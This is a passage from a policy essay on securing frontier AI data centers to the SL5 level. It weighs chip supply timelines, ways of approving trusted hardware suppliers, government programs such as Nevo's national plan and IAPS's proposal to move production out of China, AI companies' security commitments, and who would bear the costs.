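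Factory opening dates can move in either direction. TSMC first planned to open its second Arizona factory in 2026, postponed it to 2028, and then brought it forward to 2027. Output also takes time to build up once production starts. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that the first factory was still increasing production in July 2026, more than a year after production began. TSMC expected to start installing equipment in the third factory in September 2027, which makes volume production there unlikely before 2028.

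Chip design adds a separate delay. Buyers have to negotiate security features before tape-out, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop. If development takes three years, a company that asks for a new feature in January 2027 will get it in 2030, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Chipmakers are already working with TSMC on the manufacturing process it plans to put into volume production in 2028, so many design decisions for that period's chips may already be final.

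Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a company could work around one missing feature by combining many small operations into a few larger programs, checking that none of these programs can leak data, and allowing the accelerator to run nothing else. This needs no help from the chipmaker, though it makes the software more complicated. It would not protect against a chip altered in a factory.

Supplier qualification is the hardest delay to estimate. Nvidia's year and a half of qualifying Samsung's memory is a useful comparison, but Nvidia was checking whether the memory performed reliably, not whether a foreign intelligence service had someone inside the factory. Nobody has publicly run a program to qualify suppliers against RAND's highest class of attacker. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has pointed to the lack of consensus on criteria for judging whether AI is trusted. Suppliers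 cannot start preparing for an assessment until they know its criteria.

Nvidia releases a major new system about once a year, so an 18-month assessment that began at launch would finish after the next system had come out. The buyer would have to accept older hardware or begin the assessment before launch, which requires the manufacturer's help. Later assessments would be shorter if assessors could reuse what they had learned about the factory and its staff, because they would then need to check only the parts of the product that had changed.

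Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, so hardware installed in early 2027 may still be running in 2032. Unless a company replaces that hardware early, the choices it makes now will affect its security well after the task force's target dates.

However, AI companies are growing so fast that new equipment soon outnumbers the old. If a company doubles its number of accelerators every year, the ones it owns today will make up only half its fleet after one year and a quarter after two. A trusted accelerator that reached the market in 2029 could therefore account for a large share of the company's hardware by 2030, even if the company retired nothing. Slower growth would delay this. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* estimates that GPU supply could grow by 30 to 100 percent. The top figure assumes that no stage of production falls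 behind, which is doubtful given the shortages of memory and packaging.

### The case that AI companies will not wait

Skeptics can point out that suppliers have little reason to accept demanding terms. Foxconn has no free capacity until after 2028. TSMC has become increasingly open about its power over customers, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). An AI company that asks for screened engineers and a separate production line is asking such a supplier to reduce its output, when other customers would take the same chips without conditions.

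Delay is also expensive for the buyer. If a company spreads the $25.6 billion price of a 1-gigawatt site's racks evenly over five years, it loses about $430 million for each month they sit in a warehouse awaiting inspection. The company may care more about falling a month behind a competitor in research. CSIS warns that even minor bottlenecks could lead to sharp price increases and shortages, and a security check that held up a whole delivery would be one.

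The same pressures affect companies that sincerely want better security. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, thinks companies on the current path will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, which is when the task force expects the protection to matter most. A company that had not reached SL5 by then would have to stop using its best model or run it on hardware that did not meet the standard.

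One commenter in an online discussion of RAND's security levels, who described years of frustrating work in formal security, called both the isolation and the supply-chain requirements non-starters. In this person's experience, customers asked for high assurance, rejected the only measures that could provide it, and then adopted something much weaker that they treated as equivalent. The commenter leaned towards preparing for the consequences of a theft over trying to persuade companies to prevent one, but doubted that companies would prepare either, because they would first have to admit that their defenses were likely to fail.

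The commenter was anonymous and gave no specific cases, so this is weak evidence about how AI companies will behave, but the prediction is plausible. The SL5 draft is loose enough that a company under pressure could settle for very little and still call its hardware trusted. Even the US Defense Department, which has more authority over its suppliers than any AI company has, began to move away from trusted foundries.

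### The case for protecting part of the fleet

Not every accelerator would have to come from a vetted source, because Thiergart and colleagues reserve their strictest hardware rules for the weight enclaves that hold the most sensitive models. A company could keep serving older models to the public on ordinary hardware. It could also run many research experiments outside the enclaves, though still on the air-gapped SL5 network.

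A fairly small enclave could be very useful. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to hold a model with several terabytes of weights. A 64-rack pilot could run dozens of copies for a company's own researchers or for a government agency. Finding trustworthy suppliers for its 4,600 accelerators is difficult, but quantity is not the main problem, since the wafers would take up only a few hours of the first Arizona factory's planned output.

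Training is much harder to fit into a small enclave. Thiergart and colleagues include training and fine-tuning among the tasks that need direct access to the weights, so the machines for those tasks have to be inside the enclave. Limits on moving data between enclaves also make it hard to split the work across several small trusted sites. If training the most sensitive model takes hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the protected part of the fleet will be about as large as the 1-gigawatt site in the calculation. The claim that only part of the fleet needs protection is therefore much stronger for running finished models than for training new ones.

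Supporters have better evidence that orders create supply. TSMC brought its second Arizona factory forward after American customers urged it to speed up, according to Focus Taiwan. Texas had a plant for leading accelerator boards within 15 months of Nvidia's announcement. Both cases show that manufacturers can change their plans when important customers ask.

But the customers in those cases were offering enormous orders and asking for more of the same product. A pilot that needs 230 wafers would matter very little to TSMC. An order small enough to vet thoroughly is too small to give the buyer much influence over the supplier. AI companies could partly solve this problem by jointly asking for the same security features, since a chipmaker can add a feature to every accelerator it sells. A separately staffed production line would cost them more.

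Starting early would help most with decisions that are expensive to reverse. IAPS argues that building security into a data center from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want companies to choose designs that can use parts from several suppliers. For example, a company that plans its network for optical modules from more than one maker can replace a suspect brand without rebuilding the network. It can make that plan in 2027, years before anyone sells an accelerator with all the features in the draft.

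A company that mainly fears theft could begin with the few simple devices that limit outbound data, which it could get without waiting for a new chip factory. Protection against sabotage would take much longer, because it depends on the accelerators and many of the cheaper parts around them.

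## Who would approve suppliers and who would pay

Someone has to decide which manufacturers to trust, even for the few simple devices that limit outbound data. An AI company can do this itself, but it often knows too little about its suppliers to choose well, and being strict adds costs that its competitors can avoid.

### Why a company struggles to do this alone

A private company can hire former intelligence officers and buy reports from security firms, but it can't read intercepted messages that reveal, for example, which engineer at a memory plant works for a foreign government. Nevo therefore wants US intelligence agencies to send AI companies regular and emergency threat reports, and to speed up security clearances so that key employees can read classified information. In the Atlantic Council brief *Supply chain*, Brackett (2026) recommends a center where AI companies and the government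 would exchange such intelligence, but warns that the government has less capacity to help than it used to. It has dissolved the board that investigated major cyber incidents, and CISA has funding problems.

Companies would have to share information too. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government. An intelligence agency could have checked that judgment against what it knew about the attacker.

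AI companies mostly cannot use the chipmakers that the government accredits as trusted. Under the Trusted Foundry program, a Pentagon agency called the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits firms that design, manufacture, package and test chips. *Trusted Supplier Program*, from the Trusted Access Program Office, lists what the government expects of these firms, including a documented chain of custody, protection against tampering and no reasonable threat of a supply interruption. The office arranges access to the Trusted Foundry program and requires a government sponsor for every request. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use the program only when they are working for the government.

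A sponsor would not solve the problem for accelerators. The office's main contract is with GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, and has yearly options through 2033. Brown, writing for an engineering news site, quotes DMEA's director as saying that the GlobalFoundries plant in Malta, New York, has the most advanced process for custom chips of any accredited supplier. But GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometer chips in 2018, and Blackwell accelerators need a 4-nanometer process. The plant would be much more useful for the small chips that control a server or limit outbound data, because they don't need the latest process and the program is designed for low volumes.

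Strict sourcing also puts a company at a disadvantage. Suppose it adds 5 percent to the $25.6 billion price of the racks for a 1-gigawatt site and delays them by a month. That would cost about $1.7 billion, which a less careful competitor could spend on more accelerators. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom.

Nevo also attributes weak security to the fact that a company suffers only part of the harm from a successful attack. For example, a foreign state might plant back doors for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. The argument is less persuasive for theft, since a company whose weights are stolen may lose its lead. Companies therefore have more incentive to protect against theft than against sabotage, although strict sourcing helps most against sabotage.

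### Four ways to approve a supplier

The company's security chief could approve suppliers, or the company could rely on an industry certificate or a government list. The government could also own the data center and choose the suppliers itself.

| | Company's security chief | Industry certificate | Government list | Government-owned site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | The company, which depends on what suppliers disclose | The supplier and its auditor | Government agencies, partly in secret | The agency that owns the site |
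| Who bears the loss after a bad approval | The company, unless a contract makes the supplier pay | Mostly the buyer | Mostly the buyer | Taxpayers for the hardware, the AI company for a stolen model |
| How a supplier loses approval | The company stops ordering | The auditor withdraws the certificate | An agency changes the list, or a court orders it to | The agency ends the contract |
| Most likely failure | Conflict of interest | A good process but a tampered product | Outdated information or protectionism | Secrecy |

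The SL5 draft lets a company's security chief or site security manager certify that a building meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The draft does not specify who approves suppliers, but the company sets its own criteria for them, so the same person would probably approve them.

A security chief would find it hard to reject the only available accelerator, because the executives who set the chief's pay want research to continue. An independent reviewer would reduce this pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, bars organizations and individuals with a financial interest in Anthropic from conducting outside reviews of its risk reports. The same rule would suit supplier reviews.

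The company can try to make its suppliers liable. The SL5 draft includes NIST's instruction that purchase contracts identify who is responsible for supply-chain risk. But a chipmaker in high demand can insist on limiting its liability, perhaps to the price of the product. If someone hid an implant in a $4 million rack, a refund would cover little of the loss of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The company would also have to prove that the tampering happened at the supplier's factory rather than later in a warehouse.

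With an industry certificate, an outside auditor does much of the checking. SCS 9001, a supply-chain security standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an American trade group, covers how a supplier designs, sources, makes, delivers and updates its products. TIA's *Securing Converged Data Center Infrastructure Through Supply Chain Trust* cites a Paraguayan tender for modular data centers that requires registration under the standard for critical equipment. One audit can serve many buyers, so this is cheaper than having every AI company audit every supplier.

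SCS 9001 certifies a supplier's processes, not its products. A server maker could have excellent procedures for tracing parts and still employ a technician who works for a foreign intelligence service. Suppliers usually pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. A certificate can also stay valid for months after a supplier changes owners. TIA acknowledges that opaque firmware in some specialized AI components makes verification harder. The certificate seems most useful for the many ordinary suppliers that an AI company has no time to examine directly.

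DMEA publishes a list of suppliers it has accredited, while the Federal Communications Commission's Covered List names equipment and services that the agency considers a threat to national security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* mentions additions to the Covered List among recent bans on foreign-made equipment used in data centers. A list of bans is quicker to apply, but the government may never have examined a supplier that is missing from it.

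The government does not become liable by approving a supplier. The Trusted Access Program Office states that the accreditation list shows the results of an examination and is not an endorsement. American law also makes it very hard to sue the government over this kind of judgment.

Removing a company from a list can be difficult when the evidence against it is secret or weak. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company, which restricted American investment in it. The evidence included an award the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder. A federal judge blocked the listing, and the Pentagon agreed to drop it. A banned supplier needs the same ability to challenge its listing in court, because its domestic competitors have a strong incentive to lobby against its removal.

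If an intelligence agency discovers a spy at an approved factory, it may keep the factory on the list of approved suppliers for a while so that it can watch the spy without revealing what it knows. AI companies would meanwhile keep buying from the factory. An agency that recommends suppliers should therefore have a duty to warn buyers quickly, even if it can't explain why.

If the government owned the data center, it would both hold the evidence and make the purchasing decision. It could use the Trusted Foundry program where the program's chips were good enough, and could buy network encryptors that the NSA certifies for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues describe those encryptors as meeting a higher standard than the commercial ones in their draft.

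The public would find it hard to judge how well such a site worked, because the agency could classify its mistakes. IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. The AI company would also have to trust the government with its most valuable property.

None of these methods is enough on its own for the highest level of security. A sensible combination would use government warnings to exclude compromised suppliers and certificates to screen the ordinary ones. A company official would then make the final decision, and an independent reviewer would check that official's work. The company would still have to test the products.

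### Nevo's national program

Nevo's 2025 proposal would make the government responsible for much of this work. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate a two- to three-year program to make SL5 available if the country came to need it. Nevo argues that every step is worth taking even before that coordination is in place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, would begin the program's work on suppliers by mapping each component of AI hardware and software from manufacture to installation. It would identify parts that have only one source or come from an adversary country, and list the alternatives with their cost and performance. The map would also cover shipping routes and handling to show where someone could tamper with a delivery.

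A complete map of weak points in the supply chain would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Whoever compiles it could reduce the risk by classifying the most sensitive parts and giving each company only the information about its own suppliers. The map still seems worth making, because a capable attacker can already study the supply chain one company at a time, while defenders often don't know that several of their suppliers depend on the same factory.

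Nevo suggests that, once the map is complete, the government consider lists of trusted suppliers with strict security standards and a national program to oversee foreign components. The government might also invest in domestic production of the most critical parts. The main objection is the lack of agreed standards, which Brackett expects to stall policies on trusted AI infrastructure. Mapping first partly answers this objection, because officials could then start with criteria for a few critical parts and would not need a definition of trust that suited everything in the building.

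Nevo also suggests a reserve of critical components, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil. Accelerators lose value in storage much faster than oil does, so a reserve makes more sense for spare parts. If 5 percent of the accelerators at a 1-gigawatt site failed each year, a one-year supply of replacements would be 23,000 accelerators and cost about $1.3 billion. The operator could vet them all in advance, so it would not have to accept unvetted parts in an emergency. Someone would have to guard the warehouse, though, because tampering with the reserve would be an easy way to get implants into several sites at once.

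CAISI, the Defense Department and the Energy Department would first study whether an SL5 data center was feasible and whether existing buildings could be converted. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund, direct or build small pilots that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. RAND supports this order because it believes highly secure sites for finished models can be built with proven technology.

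Nevo also wants the pilots to serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous or strategically important only after training. Moving a model to a secure site protects it from later theft only if the company also deletes or secures every other copy, and a spy may already have copied it from the data center where the company trained it. A company that wanted to protect its next model from the start would need a secure place to train it.

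That is the purpose of the last stage, in which the Defense Department or the Energy Department would lead construction of full-scale SL5 sites. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. At current prices, the racks for a single 1-gigawatt site would cost $25.6 billion, not counting the building, the power supply or the extra security, so the budget would probably cover only one or two sites that could train a leading model.

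Critics can reasonably call this a subsidy for some of the world's richest companies. They can also point out that the accelerators might be several years old by the time the country needed them. The government could answer the second objection by building the shielded rooms, power supply and guard posts early and buying the accelerators later, but it would then need suppliers who could deliver trusted hardware quickly.

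Nevo claims that creating the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. This is true of a map or a feasibility study, but less so of a reserve or a government site while accelerators are scarce, because every accelerator the government buys is one a company cannot use for research.

### The proposal to move production out of China

IAPS has a narrower plan, which draws on interviews with and advice from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It also starts with a map by the Commerce Department, this time with help from the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. But the map would focus on components from China, and governments would then move production of those components to more trusted places.

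The plan relies on two powers the Commerce Department already has. The department can restrict purchases of information and communications technology from foreign adversaries, so it could write a rule against Chinese parts in AI data centers. It also controls exports of advanced American chips, and IAPS suggests using export licenses to discourage foreign buyers from combining those chips with Chinese components. The second idea is cleverer because IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centers outside the West, where an American purchasing rule might not apply.

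A rule against Chinese parts would be much easier to enforce than a judgment about whether each supplier is trustworthy, and it would apply to every company building in the United States. It would also reduce China's ability to cut off supplies in a crisis. But it would not protect against a spy in another country's factory, and IAPS acknowledges that products made elsewhere may be vulnerable too. A map of Chinese components might leave out ASPEED's Taiwanese management controllers, while Nevo's map would show how many servers depend on them.

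The rule could also be expensive because it would exclude some of the largest makers of optical modules. China might respond by restricting exports of parts that nobody else could yet supply. IAPS's plan to map first would help officials see which bans were affordable. They could start with network devices and controllers, which can send data or take over other parts, and give buyers several years to replace simple components such as connectors.

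Either map would give an AI company information it cannot easily collect alone. Nevo's map suits SL5 better because an OC5 attacker can recruit people in any country. The IAPS plan is easier to turn into law, and it could protect many data centers that will never try to reach SL5.

### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's framework, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, contains no rule about hardware suppliers in its main sections, but it recommends that the whole industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. SL4 requires a source-code audit of all hardware, so a company that followed the recommendation strictly would have to audit its accelerators.

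Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It does promise to delay development if it has a highly capable model, no competitor is close behind, and it cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. The change is good evidence that the disadvantage of acting first affects even a company that wants stronger security.

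Anthropic has been more specific about its employees' devices than about its servers. In October 2024, it published a non-binding plan to buy those devices directly from vetted manufacturers and to keep a list of approved hardware and accessories. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections in that plan, so the practice may continue. The practice covers laptops but not the machines that hold most copies of the weights.

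On October 19, 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) added goals for data center physical security and platform security because the company is building more of its own data centers. Anthropic aims to make most of its security improvements by July 1, 2027. The announcement does not mention suppliers, but Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version, so the internal version may contain more.

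Anthropic has also become more optimistic about isolation. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that it had also considered studying whether confidential computing could protect a model throughout its development, but it did not choose that study as one of its first two projects. None of the listed projects concerns choosing hardware suppliers.

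According to Nevo's essay, Google DeepMind's framework in 2025 was to raise its security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 includes a review of every new supplier, so the plan implied at least a basic check of server makers. Nevo writes that OpenAI's framework did not commit it to specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These descriptions are more than a year old, and either company may have promised more since.

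Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens so soon, AI companies will run those systems on hardware they have already bought or ordered, under whatever supplier checks they use now.

### Dividing the cost

The cost of checking a supplier depends little on how much a company buys from it. If a thorough assessment of one accelerator maker and its main subcontractors cost $50 million, it would add 0.2 percent to the price of the racks for a 1-gigawatt site, but almost 20 percent for a 10-megawatt pilot. If every buyer paid for its own assessment, strict rules would favor the largest companies, and suppliers would have to answer the same questions many times.

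It would make sense for the government to pay for work that every buyer can use, such as the supply-chain map, threat reports and test laboratories. Nevo also wants the government to help chipmakers adopt anti-tamper technology that it has so far kept to itself. AI companies would pay for their own hardware and inspections. Chipmakers could spread the cost of new security features over all their customers, although many of those customers don't need protection from a foreign intelligence service.

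Someone also has to pay to replace hardware when its supplier loses approval after the hardware is in use. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small American telephone and internet companies replace equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission later put the cost at $4.98 billion, and Congress did not cover the difference until December 2024. In the meantime, some companies kept using equipment that the government had called a security threat. A rule for AI data centers should settle in advance who pays for replacements, because a company that must pay the full cost has a strong reason to dispute the evidence against its supplier.

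A rule that applied to every American AI company would stop careless firms from gaining a domestic advantage over careful ones. The strongest economic objection is that it would not raise costs for Chinese developers. But a Chinese developer that obtained stolen weights would avoid the whole cost of training the model, which could easily be worth more than a 5 percent difference in hardware prices.
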